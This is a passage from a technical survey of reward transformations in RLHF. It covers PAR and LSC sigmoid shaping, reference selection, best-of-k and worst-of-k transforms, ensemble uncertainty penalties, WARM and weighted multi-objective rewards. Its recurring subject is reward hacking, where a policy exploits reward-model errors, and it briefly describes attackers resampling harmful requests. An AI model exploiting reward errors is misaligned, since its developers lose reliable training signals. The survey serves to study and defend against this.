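Well above the reference, the PAR and LSC curves are almost the same apart from a constant. In the example with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.999, both give factors of 1.01 and 1.09. Below the reference, the curves differ. For two bad responses that beat the reference with probability 0.01 and 0.001, the raw reward at $\beta = 1$ favours the less bad one by a factor of 10.1 and LSC by a factor of 10, but PAR by only 1.01.

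LSC therefore seems the better choice where avoiding very bad responses matters most, as with dangerous advice, because its reward still rises when a terrible response becomes merely bad. But the reward has no lower limit. A response that scores 50 below the reference gets a reward of about −50, so LSC breaks Fu and colleagues' first principle and can still destabilise the critic. PAR avoids this, but it gives bad and terrible responses nearly the same reward.

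PAR's limits on the reward also limit how far training can shift the policy. Any two responses have rewards that differ by less than 1, so training multiplies the odds of one over the other by less than $\exp(1/\beta)$. LSC limits the reward only from above. Its maximum is 0, and a response that scores the same as the reference gets $\log 0.5$, so training multiplies the odds of any other response over that one by at most $2^{1/\beta}$.

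How much these limits restrain the policy depends on $\beta$. PAR's limit is 2.7 at $\beta = 1$, about 22,000 at 0.1, and about $7 \times 10^{86}$ at 0.005, the default in Fu and colleagues' comparison of methods. At $\beta = 0.005$, even the step from 0.99 to 0.999 has a factor of 6. A weak KL penalty therefore makes the flat part of the curve steep again, and the length of the run then restrains the policy more than the ideal solution does. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists bounded, centred rewards with diminishing returns among the defences against reward hacking. It also warns that reshaping a reward can't withstand overly aggressive optimisation, and recommends also limiting how far the policy drifts.

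### Setting the reference

The reference determines where the curve flattens. In the earlier three-response example, A, B and C had raw rewards of 0, 1 and 2, which led to probabilities of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67 at $\beta = 1$. The table shows the probabilities after each transformation.

| Reference reward | A, B, C under LSC | A, B, C under PAR |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 |
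| 1 | 0.18, 0.33, 0.49 | 0.26, 0.33, 0.41 |
| 7 | 0.09, 0.25, 0.66 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 |

If the reference is too low, every response counts as good and the policy learns nothing from either reward. If it is too high, LSC becomes a straight line and reproduces the raw reward. Under PAR, the policy stops learning in that case too, because every response is on the flat bottom of the sigmoid. Fu and colleagues tested a curve with this fault, a steeper sigmoid shifted three units to the right. Its slope at zero, where training begins, is nearly 700 times smaller than PAR's.

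Wang and colleagues recommend a reference that represents a good response, is within the policy's reach, and lies where the reward model's scores are still meaningful. For harmlessness they use canned refusals, which are good enough because declining to answer does no harm. For helpfulness they use the 85th percentile of the base policy's rewards on each prompt. To estimate it, they assume that these rewards follow a bell curve and train one model to predict the mean and another to predict the standard deviation. The 85th percentile is then about 1.04 standard deviations above the mean. Roughly one in seven of the base policy's responses already scores above this reference.

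Wang and colleagues tuned the reference and found the 85th percentile a good default. PAR samples its reference responses at random from the base policy, so they are typical rather than good, and its reward starts to level off sooner. A single fixed reference, such as zero for every prompt, is worse than either, because the offset $C(x)$ means that zero may be far too high for one prompt and far too low for another.

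### Clipping, rescaling and win rates

Other common ways of treating a reward differ from LSC and PAR in whether they bend the scale, and where.

| Method | Training reward | At the top | At the bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive reward | raw reward minus the average reference reward | no limit | no limit |
| Min-max scaling | (raw reward − lowest so far) / (highest so far − lowest so far) | straight up to 1 | straight down to 0 |
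| Clipping | raw reward, held within one standard deviation of its running mean | sudden stop | sudden stop |
| LSC | log σ(raw reward − reference) | levels off at 0 | no limit |
| PAR | σ(raw reward − reference) | levels off at 1 | levels off at 0 |

The *contrastive reward*, which Fu and colleagues attribute to Shen and colleagues, only shifts the reward scale for each prompt. It can make training less noisy, but it doesn't change the ideal solution.

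Min-max scaling bounds the reward, but at any moment it is a linear function of the raw reward, so it has the same effect as a stronger KL penalty. If the raw rewards seen so far span 20 points, dividing by 20 is equivalent to raising $\beta$ from 0.005 to 0.1. When the policy finds responses with higher scores, the span widens and each raw point adds less to the training reward. The training reward therefore levels off over time, but at any one moment a one-point gain still counts the same at the top of the scale as in the middle.

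Clipping levels off, but abruptly. If rewards follow a bell curve, about 16% of responses lie above the upper limit, and all of them get the same training reward. Clipping is also sensitive to the offset, because the limits are the same for every prompt. If the reward model scores all the responses to one prompt above the upper limit, the policy learns nothing from that prompt. Fu and colleagues also tried $\tanh$, the hyperbolic tangent, on centred rewards. Because $\tanh(t) = 2\sigma(2t) - 1$, this is equivalent to PAR with the centred reward doubled before taking the sigmoid and $\beta$ halved.

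A bounded objective can also come directly from the comparisons. In 2023, Azar and colleagues proposed maximising the probability that the trained policy's response beats one from the base policy, minus a KL penalty. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the reward for each response is then its average probability of beating a response from the base policy. PAR estimates this quantity with a few reference responses. PAR can therefore be seen as a way to maximise the win rate against the base policy, whereas LSC is meant to sample responses that count as good.

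### Differences between very good responses

Levelling off shrinks the differences between high rewards, whether they reflect real improvements or errors in the reward. Wang and colleagues argue that if the reference is already good, a person would see little difference between a response that beats it with probability 0.99 and one that beats it with probability 0.999. The Bradley-Terry model they rely on seems to contradict this. The two rewards differ by 2.31, so the model predicts that 91% of people would prefer the second response in a side-by-side comparison.

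The two claims could both be true, because people can agree almost unanimously that one answer is better even when the difference is small. But the comparisons can't show whether the difference is small. Two answers to a medical question might both be far better than the reference, yet only one might give the correct dose. The stronger defence of levelling off is therefore that the reward model is unreliable at high scores. If those scores were accurate, flattening them would throw away real information.

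It would also distort the proportions of people's preferences. In the earlier example of a 60/40 split between A and B, LSC at $\beta = 1$ with B as the reference gives A only 55%.

A developer could keep rewarding improvements among very good responses by raising the reference as the policy improves, for example by re-estimating the 85th percentile from its latest responses. These responses would then return to the steep part of the curve. But so would responses that score highly because of a flaw in the reward model, and training would no longer slow down as scores rise. The choice between a fixed and a moving reference therefore depends on how far the developer trusts high scores.

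With GRPO, a flat top may do little to slow learning. Suppose a group of three responses has raw rewards of 4, 5 and 6 relative to the reference. PAR turns these into 0.982, 0.993 and 0.998, which are almost equal, but GRPO then divides by the group's spread, which enlarges the differences again. The best response's advantage is 1.00, only slightly less than the 1.22 it would get under the raw reward, though the curve still changes the relative spacing of the three responses.

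### Shapes for best-of-k and worst-of-k

The argument for levelling off assumes that users see a single response sampled from the trained policy. Some developers instead use best-of-$k$, which samples $k$ responses and shows the user only the highest-scoring one. Improving a mediocre response then achieves little, since the user will probably never see it.

In *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO*, Takakura, Wachi and colleagues (2026) derive the training reward for a developer who wants the highest average reward after best-of-$k$ selection. The slope of this training reward at a given response is $k u^{k-1}$, where $u$ is the share of the policy's own responses that score lower. For $k = 4$, the slope is 0.5 at the median, 2.9 at the 90th percentile and 4 at the top. The curve gets steeper toward the top, whereas LSC and PAR level off.

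*InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2024) reaches a similar result for win rates. It proves that for any way of selecting responses at the time of use, ordinary KL-penalised training on some transformed reward gives the optimal policy. In general, the right transformation depends on the trained policy, which makes it impractical to compute for a real model. The paper's practical method first converts the raw reward into a rank $u$, the share of the base policy's responses to the same prompt that score lower, estimated from 100 samples per prompt. Adding an offset $C(x)$ to the reward leaves $u$ unchanged, as does any other strictly increasing change. The method then applies a function to $u$ that suits the planned use.

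| Use of the trained policy | Function of u | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| One ordinary response | $u$ | every step in rank counts equally |
| Best of 4 | $e^{10u}$ | steps near the top count most |
| Worst of 4 | $-e^{-10u}$ | steps near the bottom count most |

The function in the first row is exactly optimal for the win rate against the base policy. The other two came from calculations on simple idealised models. Balashankar and colleagues show that, under simplifying assumptions, the win rate and KL divergence depend on the function applied to $u$ and not on the base policy or reward model. They could therefore compare functions without training anything, and the functions in the other two rows performed almost as well as the best curves they could compute numerically.

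Best-of-$k$ sampling from the base policy multiplies each response's probability by $k u^{k-1}$, because the other $k-1$ draws must all score lower. Training on $\log u$ multiplies it by a constant times $u^{1/\beta}$. The two factors are equal when $\beta = 1/(k-1)$, so using $\log u$ as the reward with that $\beta$ trains the policy to produce in one draw what best-of-$k$ would select. LSC is also a logarithm, but of the probability that a response beats one reference response instead of its rank among many.

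Worst-of-$k$ describes an attacker who repeats a harmful request until the model gives a harmful response. The developer then needs even the worst response to be acceptable, and the best reward transformation is steep for bad responses and flat for good ones. LSC has nearly this shape, which suggests that it is better suited to training for harmlessness than to training a helpful assistant whose responses a reward model will filter.

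Balashankar and colleagues tested these functions with PPO on a small version of Google's PaLM 2, with a larger version as the judge. After best-of-4 selection, the win rate was up to 3% higher than the best competing method's for helpfulness and up to 8% higher for summaries, and after worst-of-4 selection it was up to 5% higher for harmlessness. These gains are modest, and the judge agreed with human labels only about 77% of the time. Chow et al. (2025), in *Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models*, trained Gemma 2B directly for best-of-$k$ use and raised its score on a set of mathematics problems from 26.8% to 30.8%. Their trained models mixed their best responses with more varied ones, which helps when a later step chooses among them. Both experiments used models that are now several generations old.

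The function $e^{10u}$ conflicts only partly with the case for levelling off, because $u$ is a rank. If the base policy's rewards follow a bell curve, the slope of $e^{10u}$ with respect to the raw reward is greatest about 1.4 standard deviations above the mean, near the 92nd percentile. At three standard deviations, the slope has fallen to about 7% of its peak. Estimating the rank from 100 samples also caps the reward, since every response that beats all 100 gets $u = 1$. The function therefore emphasizes the best responses the base policy already writes and gives no extra reward for raw scores far beyond them. Takakura and colleagues' version has no such cap, because it ranks each response against the current policy, which keeps improving.

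That makes their version more dependent on an accurate reward model. A developer who trains for the highest scores and then selects the highest-scoring responses relies on those scores twice. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, warn that drawing more responses and keeping the best can make performance worse, because an imperfect reward model eventually leads to the selection of responses that the model overrates.

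## The case for lowering rewards that are uncertain

Levelling off discounts every high score, including the accurate ones. A developer who knew which scores were unreliable could lower only those, but an ordinary reward model outputs a single number whether its training data held thousands of similar comparisons or none. Developers usually address this by training an *ensemble*, several reward models for the same property, and treating disagreement between them as a sign that a score is uncertain.

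Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same data, varying only the random seed, which set the starting values of the final layer and the order of the examples. Such models tend to agree on responses like those in the training data, but this data doesn't determine how they should score unfamiliar responses.

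### Mean, minimum and variance penalty

Let $r_1, \dots, r_k$ be the scores that $k$ models give to one response. Coste and colleagues compared three ways of turning them into a training reward:

$$u_{\text{mean}} = \bar r = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} r_i, \qquad u_{\text{min}} = \min_i r_i, \qquad u_{\text{var}} = \bar r - \lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}(r_i - \bar r)^2.$$

The last rule subtracts a multiple $\lambda$ of the variance between models. In the table, five models score two responses to the same prompt. Their scores for A are nearly equal. Four of them score B higher than A, but the fifth scores it much lower.

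| Response | Five scores | Mean | Minimum | Penalty, λ = 0.1 | Penalty, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.8, 1.9, 2.0, 2.1, 2.2 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 2.00 | 1.99 |
| B | 3.0, 3.5, 3.5, 4.0, −1.0 | 2.6 | −1.0 | 2.27 | 0.93 |

B scores higher under the mean and the smaller penalty, and A scores higher under the minimum and the larger penalty. Coste and colleagues used $\lambda = 0.5$ for best-of-$k$ and 0.1 for PPO.

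The mean offers little protection against a single faulty reward model. If one model in five overrates a response by $d$, the mean rises by $d/5$, so a policy can keep raising its reward by increasing $d$. Taking the minimum prevents this as long as at least one model doesn't overrate the response. Under the variance penalty, if the other four models agree, the reward changes by $d/5 - 0.16\lambda d^2$. At $\lambda = 0.5$, this change is positive when $d$ is below 2.5 and negative when it is above. At $\lambda = 0.1$, the threshold is 12.5, which leaves the policy a lot of room to exploit the faulty model.

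Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three rules from one formula. Imagine an adversary who reweights the models to make the average score as low as possible, but pays $\beta$ times the KL divergence from equal weights. The algebra that gave $\pi^*$ applies again with the sign of the reward reversed. The adversary weights each model in proportion to $e^{-r_i/\beta}$, and the resulting reward is

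$$u = -\beta \log\Big(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} e^{-r_i/\beta}\Big).$$

A large $\beta$ makes reweighting expensive, and the result approaches the mean. As $\beta$ shrinks to zero, all the weight moves to the lowest score. If the uncertainty about a reward follows a bell curve, the formula reduces to the mean minus $1/(2\beta)$ times the variance, so it also supplies a value for $\lambda$. For response B, the exact formula and the variance penalty give these rewards:

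| β | λ = 1/(2β) | Exact formula | Variance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 | 2.42 | 2.43 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.93 |
| 0.1 | 5 | −0.84 | −14.1 |

In the last row, the variance penalty puts B far below −1.0, the lowest score that any of the models gave it. Hahami and colleagues acknowledge that no weighting of the models could justify such a value. They still recommend the variance version as the default, because a small ensemble gives too little information about the rest of the distribution's shape. Even the variance estimate has a relative error of about 71% with five models.

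For simplicity, Hahami and colleagues set the adversary's $\beta$ equal to the weight of the policy's KL penalty, but the two can differ. Setting them equal can make the penalty for uncertainty extremely large. At a KL weight of 0.01, the formula would then give $\lambda = 50$, whereas Coste and colleagues used $\lambda = 0.1$ with that weight in their PPO runs.

### Centring each model's scores

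All of this assumes that the models' scores share a zero point. By default they don't, because the comparisons determine each model's scores only up to an offset $C_i(x)$, which can differ from prompt to prompt. If the fifth model's offset on some prompt is −10, it gives nearly every response the lowest score, so the minimum is nearly always that model's score, and the other four have little effect. On the next prompt, a different model may determine the minimum. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) calls the minimum and the median "meaningless" when the models' constants differ.

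The mean is safe, since the offsets average to one constant per prompt, which has no effect on the ideal solution. The variance is not. Across the models,

$$\mathrm{Var}(r_i + C_i) = \mathrm{Var}(r_i) + \mathrm{Var}(C_i) + 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(r_i, C_i).$$

The second term drops out because it is the same for every response to the prompt. The covariance differs between responses, so a response loses reward if the models that favour it happen to have high offsets.

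Eisenstein and colleagues settle each model's offset during reward model training by adding a small multiple of $(r(x,y_w) + r(x,y_l))^2$ to the loss, which pulls the midpoint of each pair of rewards towards zero. A developer with finished models can instead subtract each model's own score for a reference response. Each model's error on that response then becomes a new offset, so averaging over several references is better. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty estimates for reward models, calls centring a crucial step that practitioners often overlook.

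### When averaging helps

Suppose each model's error has variance $s^2$, and the errors of any two models have correlation $\rho$. The variance of the sum of $k$ errors has $k$ terms of $s^2$ and $k(k-1)$ terms of $\rho s^2$. Dividing by $k^2$ gives the variance of the mean:

$$s^2\Big(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}\Big).$$

| Correlation ρ | 5 models | 10 models | Limit for many models |
|---|---|---|---|
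| 0 | 0.20 s² | 0.10 s² | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 s² | 0.55 s² | 0.50 s² |
| 0.8 | 0.84 s² | 0.82 s² | 0.80 s² |

Averaging five models removes 80% of the error variance if their errors are independent. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, averaging removes 16%, about as much as 1.2 independent models would, and adding more models barely helps.

Correlation also makes disagreement between the models a weaker sign of error. The expected variance between their scores, estimated with the usual divisor $k-1$, is $s^2(1-\rho)$, so at $\rho = 0.8$ only a fifth of the error variance appears as disagreement. If all five models overrate a response by the same amount, their scores are identical and no penalty applies. How an ensemble is built therefore matters as much as how many models it has. Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models built on the same pretrained network agree more than those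 built on separately pretrained ones, but separate pretraining takes far more compute than training a few extra reward models.

### Averaging parameters instead of scores

Scoring responses with an ensemble of five reward models takes five times the memory and computation of scoring them with one. *WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by merging the models before policy training begins. It fine-tunes $M$ reward models from the same pretrained network, varying the order of the data, the learning rate and other settings, then averages each parameter across the models, $\phi = \frac{1}{M}\sum_i \phi_i$. Developers still have to run $M$ fine-tunings, but the policy trains against a single model of ordinary size.

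Averaging the parameters of networks trained from scratch usually produces a network that performs badly. Shared pretraining keeps the parameters of fine-tuned models close together, and Ramé and colleagues found that averaging the parameters of two such models produced a network at least as accurate as the two were on average. When the parameters are close enough, the merged model's score is also approximately the average of the separate models' scores.

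In a simplified mathematical setting, Ramé and colleagues show that merging reward models by averaging their parameters can filter noise better than averaging their scores. If each run learns some feature with probability $p$, averaging the scores of many models gives that feature a weight of $p$, while merging gives it $p^2$. A quirk that one run in five picks up therefore gets a weight of 0.04 instead of 0.2. A feature that every run learns keeps its full weight under both methods, so merging does not filter out biases that all the runs share. Ramé and colleagues name reliance on length as a bias that WARM, their merging method, would probably reproduce.

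WARM can therefore substitute for the ensemble mean and takes less compute. It can't replace the minimum or the variance penalty, because those need separate scores and the merged model produces only one. It also can't combine models with different architectures or pretraining, whose errors are most likely to differ.

### Uncertainty from a single model

Other methods save computation but keep an estimate of uncertainty. Some ensembles share one large network and differ only in small output layers, as *UMM-RM* (2025) describes. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses no ensemble. Its reward model outputs quantiles, which are estimates of the values below which the true reward falls with given probabilities. The median serves as the reward, and the width of an interval between two quantiles measures the uncertainty. The method uses held-out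 examples to set how many quantiles the interval spans, so that it contains the true reward with a chosen frequency. During GRPO, a response with a wide interval gets less weight in the policy update.

In one example, four responses answer a request for a brief, practical tip. A concise, useful answer scores 8, while a wordy one full of bold type and buzzwords scores 20 and raises the group's mean to 9. GRPO then gives the concise answer an advantage of −0.15 and the wordy one +1.66, so training discourages the better response. If the score of 20 had a wide uncertainty interval, lowering it to account for that uncertainty would reduce its influence.

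This method needs a numerical score for each training response, not just comparisons between responses, because its loss measures the quantiles against an observed reward. Pan and colleagues' theorems on how often the interval contains the true reward assume that new responses come from the same distribution as the held-out examples. The guarantee matters most during policy training, but training moves the policy's responses away from that distribution, so the guarantee no longer applies.

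No method of estimating uncertainty is clearly best. *RewardUQ* compared four other methods, including ensembles and a Bayesian output layer, and none did best in every setting. The results depended most on the model's size and the network it was initialized from. The comparison measured accuracy and calibration on preference data, but did not train policies with the estimates.

### The objection from novelty

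Reward models often disagree most on responses unlike the training data, and some of those responses are excellent. In the earlier example, B might be an original solution that four models score correctly and the fifth scores too low. Without the fifth model, B's mean is 3.5, well above A's 2.0. The minimum and the larger penalty would steer the policy away from the better response, and Coste and colleagues acknowledge that taking the minimum can reduce performance because it is conservative.

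Theory sometimes favours raising uncertain rewards instead. Hahami and colleagues also derive an optimistic formula, $\beta \log \mathbb{E}[e^{r/\beta}]$, by averaging over the uncertainty with Bayes' rule. If the possible rewards follow a bell curve, this equals their mean plus $1/(2\beta)$ times their variance, so uncertainty raises the reward. Researchers also use uncertainty as an exploration bonus, as *RewardUQ* notes, because training can't reveal which uncertain responses are good if the policy never produces them.

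Supporters of the penalty reply that training tends to favor responses whose scores are too high, even if an uncertain score is equally likely to be too low. Suppose a policy can choose among 100 equally good responses, and the reward error has a standard deviation of 0.2 on half of them and 2 on the other half. The highest score will almost certainly come from the more uncertain half, and that response will be overrated by about 4.5 on average. Hahami and colleagues therefore reserve the optimistic formula for cases where reward hacking is not a concern.

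Supporters of lowering uncertain rewards can also answer that the alternative is often a KL penalty, which is blunter because it applies even to departures from the base policy that every reward model supports. Eisenstein and colleagues argue that training should move away from the base policy where there is high confidence of an improvement. Coste and colleagues prevented overoptimisation in PPO with a KL weight of 0.01 when they used either the minimum reward across several models or a variance penalty. With a single reward model, they needed a weight of 0.2, and performance fell.

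The reply justifies some penalty, but the original solution still loses reward. To recover the solution, the developer has to find out whether it is good, for instance by asking human raters to judge the responses on which the reward models disagree most, then retraining the reward models on the results. If the raters like the solution, the disagreement and the penalty both shrink. Without new labels, the policy may never produce that solution again.

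### How this differs from levelling off

PAR flattens high scores whether or not they are reliable, but it needs only one reward model and no estimate of uncertainty. It also limits how much the policy can gain from a reward model's errors, including errors that every model in an ensemble would share. An uncertainty penalty can lower even a middling score when the models disagree, but it leaves high scores alone when they agree. The penalty therefore preserves more of the information in the reward, but only if disagreement predicts error well.

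Fu and colleagues note that developers can combine PAR with defences in the reward model. With an ensemble, it matters whether the sigmoid is applied before or after averaging. If the scores of A and B are measured from each model's reference, averaging first and then applying the sigmoid gives A 0.88 and B 0.93, so B still wins. Applying the sigmoid to each score and then averaging gives A 0.88 and B 0.83, so A wins. B's four high scores gain little from being so high, while the fifth model's low score still counts almost in full. Above the reference, where the curve flattens, applying the sigmoid first therefore acts as an uncertainty penalty with no $\lambda$ to choose. Below the reference, PAR's curve bends the other way and disagreement raises the average, whereas LSC penalises disagreement at every score.

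## The case for a weighted sum of rewards

An ensemble combines several estimates of one property. Developers also have to combine rewards for different properties, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, where a high score and a low score can both be correct. The usual method is to multiply each of the $d$ rewards by a fixed weight and add the results:

$$u(x,y) = \sum_{i=1}^{d} w_i\, r_i(x,y).$$

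The exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, so the ideal solution to the KL-penalised objective becomes

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, \prod_{i=1}^{d} \exp\!\big(w_i\, r_i(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

Each reward multiplies a response's base probability by its own factor. In an earlier example, one response scored 0 for helpfulness and 5 for harmlessness, and another scored 2 for each. The table gives their combined factors for $\beta = 1$ and a harmlessness weight of 1.

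| Helpfulness weight | Factor for the 0, 5 response | Factor for the 2, 2 response | Odds multiplier, first over second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 148 | 55 | 2.7 |
| 1.5 | 148 | 148 | 1 |
| 3 | 148 | 2,981 | 0.05 |

At a helpfulness weight of 1.5, training favours neither response, because 2 extra points of helpfulness make up for 3 fewer points of harmlessness. The weights determine how much of one property makes up for a loss in another, and this ratio is the same at every score and on every prompt.

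A weighted sum needs no reference response, because the rewards' offsets add up to one constant per prompt, which cancels just as the offset of a single raw reward does. Doubling all the weights has the same effect as halving $\beta$, so with two rewards a developer chooses two numbers, the ratio between the weights and the overall strength of training.

### Why every efficient trade-off has its weights

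Addition looks like an arbitrary choice among many possible formulas. The best argument that it isn't arbitrary comes from geometry. Let $R_i(\pi)$ be the average of reward $i$ over a policy's responses, so that with two rewards each policy is a point on a graph. Take any two policies, $\pi_a$ and $\pi_b$, and toss a biased coin before each response, using $\pi_a$ with probability $\alpha$ and $\pi_b$ otherwise. The result is itself a policy, with average rewards

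$$R_i = \alpha R_i(\pi_a) + (1-\alpha) R_i(\pi_b).$$

By varying $\alpha$, a developer can reach every point on the straight line between the two policies. The set of achievable averages is therefore *convex*, meaning that it contains the line between any two of its points, so its edge never curves inward.

A policy is *efficient* if no other policy raises one average reward without lowering another. The combinations of average rewards that would improve on an efficient policy form a convex set that no policy can reach. The combinations that policies can reach also form a convex set, so a straight line separates the two (or a flat surface, if there are more than two rewards). The slope of that line gives nonnegative weights for which no policy has a higher weighted sum than the efficient one. So whichever efficient policy a developer wants, it maximizes some weighted sum of the rewards.

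But other policies may tie with it. If the only two responses score 10 and 0 on one reward and 0 and 10 on the other, then at equal weights every mixture of them has a weighted sum of 5, so the sum doesn't favor a 70/30 mixture over any other. The KL penalty removes such ties. The KL divergence of a mixture of two policies is never higher than the weighted average of their divergences, so the geometric argument still works if closeness to the base policy is treated as another property to trade off. For any positive $\beta$ the optimum is unique, and training with the right weights leads to exactly the policy the developer wanted.

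### Averages and single responses

The argument is about averages, but a user sees only one response. Suppose someone asks how to lose weight fast. Response A is a detailed crash diet that scores 10 for helpfulness and 0 for harmlessness. Response B is a refusal that scores 0 for helpfulness and 10 for harmlessness. Response C is cautious general advice. The table shows each response's weighted sum, using weights that add up to 1, for two possible versions of C.

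| Helpfulness weight | A | B | C scoring 4, 4 | C scoring 6, 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3 | 7 | 4 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| 0.7 | 7 | 3 | 4 | 6 |

If C scores 4 on both rewards, no weights make it the best response. Giving A half the time and B half the time averages 5 on both rewards, so C is inefficient by that measure. At equal weights, with $\beta = 0.1$ and a uniform base policy, the ideal policy gives C about once in 44,000 responses. A developer might well prefer C anyway, since the mixture gives half of the users a dangerous diet. If C scores 6 on both, it is the best response for any helpfulness weight between 0.4 and 0.6, and the ideal policy at equal weights almost always gives it.

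The argument also assumes that training can produce any policy. A network of limited size may be unable to imitate a mixture of two others, and gradient training may not find the best policy that network can represent. The developer could still toss the coin to choose between two trained networks, but would have to run both.

These limits bear on an argument from drug design against weighted sums. In *C-MORAL*, Gao, Jeon and colleagues (2026) trained language models to edit a candidate drug molecule, improving its deficient properties while keeping its satisfactory ones within a tolerance. They argue that the trade-off curve between drug properties is typically "strictly concave" and that maximising a linear sum over such a curve "inevitably drives the solution toward the extremes".

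This claim is backwards as worded. When higher scores are better, a concave curve bulges outward, as in the case where C scores 6 and 6, and maximizing a weighted sum can select a point in the middle. Solutions jump to the extremes when the curve bends inward, which is presumably what Gao and colleagues mean. The curve can bend inward for single molecules, but not for the average rewards of unrestricted policies, because mixing policies gives the averages in between. This doesn't help a chemist much, since a mixture may just produce two molecules that each fail a different test.

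Their experiment is better evidence than the geometry. It measured the success rate, the share of cases in which a molecule improved every deficient property by a required margin and kept the others within tolerance. The team kept the best of 20 candidates for each starting molecule. The figures below are for a model built on Mistral 7B and trained with GRPO. The geometric mean, the $N$th root of the product of $N$ scores, is low if any score is close to zero.

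| Training reward | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 33.7% |
| Ordinary mean of the scores | 24.2% |
| Geometric mean | 39.7% |
| Geometric mean, with all scores first put on a common 0 to 1 scale | 48.9% |

The ordinary mean is a weighted sum with equal weights, and training on it made the model worse than no training. Differences in units may be part of the cause. The required margin was 1.0 for one property, a measure of how readily the molecule dissolves in fat, and 0.1 for most of the others. In a sum of raw values, meeting the first target therefore counts ten times as much as meeting one of those others. Gao and colleagues did not test the ordinary mean with scores on the common scale, which would have separated the effect of units from the effect of addition. A variant that standardised each property within each group of sampled molecules, and so removed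 most of the difference in units, did even worse with the ordinary mean, at 9.5%. So units are probably not the whole explanation, and adding the scores seems to be the wrong objective for a task where one molecule must pass every test.

A defender of weighted sums could add another reward, worth 1 if a response passes every test and 0 otherwise. The convexity argument then applies to that property too. But the new reward is itself a non-linear combination of the scores, so a defender who adds it has conceded most of the case against using only a weighted sum of the original scores.

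### Choosing the weights

The convexity argument shows that suitable weights exist but not how to find them. Developers often train with several settings and inspect the results. In *Many Preferences, Few Policies*, Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2026) point out that someone who considers helpfulness three times as important as harmlessness may still be surprised by the policy that weights of 0.75 and 0.25 produce. In one of their examples, the prompt was "Is it wrong to kill rabbits for fun?" Equal weights on two rewards gave almost the same answer as using one of them alone, while weights of about 0.70 and 0.30 gave an answer unlike the one from either reward alone.

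A developer can also fit the weights $w_i$ to raters' judgments of which of two responses is better overall. The fit uses the Bradley-Terry loss, with the difference in weighted sums as the reward gap. It accounts for differences in units, since multiplying a reward by ten divides its fitted weight by ten. The data must include pairs in which each response is better on some property, because a response that is better on every property has the higher weighted sum under any positive weights.

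Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI used a related method in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*. A grading model checks a response for simple features, such as whether it apologizes or lectures the user. Each feature has a weight, and the weighted total is added to the score from an ordinary learned reward model. The team fitted the weights so that the combined score ranks responses in the order the safety policy calls for, which puts the rules on the same scale as the learned reward. When the policy changes, developers can rewrite the rules and refit a handful of weights without collecting new human comparisons. However, the weights are fitted to one reward model. If developers retrain that model and its scores spread out, the rules lose influence until the weights are refitted.

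Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ENCORE*, set weights without any fitting. They had Llama 3 70B rate about 70,000 pairs of responses against ten safety rules, such as avoiding discrimination. For each rule they computed the entropy $H_k$ of its ratings, which is zero if the rule always gives the same rating and largest if it gives every rating equally often. Rules with higher entropy were worse at picking the response that people preferred, with a correlation of −0.93 across the ten rules. The method therefore gives each rule a weight of

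$$w_k = \frac{e^{-H_k/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{-H_j/\tau}},$$

with $\tau = 2$ by default. The team then trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model to predict the ratings and tested it on the safety part of RewardBench, a benchmark that checks whether a reward model ranks the better of two responses higher. With the entropy weights it scored 88.5%, against 85.5% with equal weights and 86.0% with a small network that chose the weights for each prompt. Most of the gain over equal weights came from one of the five test sets, where accuracy rose from 79.4% to 91.9%.

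Li and colleagues did not train a policy with these weights in that test, so they showed a gain only in ranking accuracy. Their theoretical support is also weaker than it looks. They prove that gradient training leaves a rule's weight near zero if the rule doesn't rate better responses higher, but that result concerns accuracy rather than entropy. A rule that spread its ratings evenly and always rated the better response higher would have high entropy and perfect accuracy. A rule that gave every response full marks would have zero entropy, so it would get the largest weight while contributing nothing to the ranking. The correlation across ten rules suggests that such cases were rare in this data. Even where entropy tracks accuracy, it indicates only how far to trust a rule's ratings, so a developer still has to decide how much the rule matters.

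### Changing the balance after training

Fixing the weights before training is awkward if nobody knows which balance they want until they see it. The form of the ideal solution offers a way around this. Let $\pi^*_i$ be the ideal policy for reward $i$ alone, proportional to $\pi_0 \exp(r_i/\beta)$. If the weights add up to 1, then

$$\prod_{i=1}^{d} \pi^*_i(y \mid x)^{w_i} \;\propto\; \pi_0(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{d} w_i\, r_i(x,y)/\beta\Big),$$

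which is the ideal policy for the weighted sum. A developer who has trained one policy per reward can in principle get every weighting between them by averaging the logarithms of their probabilities. Some methods do this one token at a time as the model writes, which is an approximation, because the exact formula applies to whole responses. It also means running every policy at once.

*Rewarded Soups*, by Ramé, Couairon and colleagues (2023), averages the policies' parameters instead. The developer fine-tunes one copy of the same starting model on each reward and then sets $\theta = \sum_i w_i \theta_i$, much as WARM later did with reward models. The result is a single network the same size as the starting model, and changing the weights $w_i$ takes no further training. As with WARM, this relies on the copies staying close together, so that averaging their parameters approximates averaging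 their log-probabilities. Training hard on very different rewards moves the copies apart, which leaves less reason to trust the approximation.

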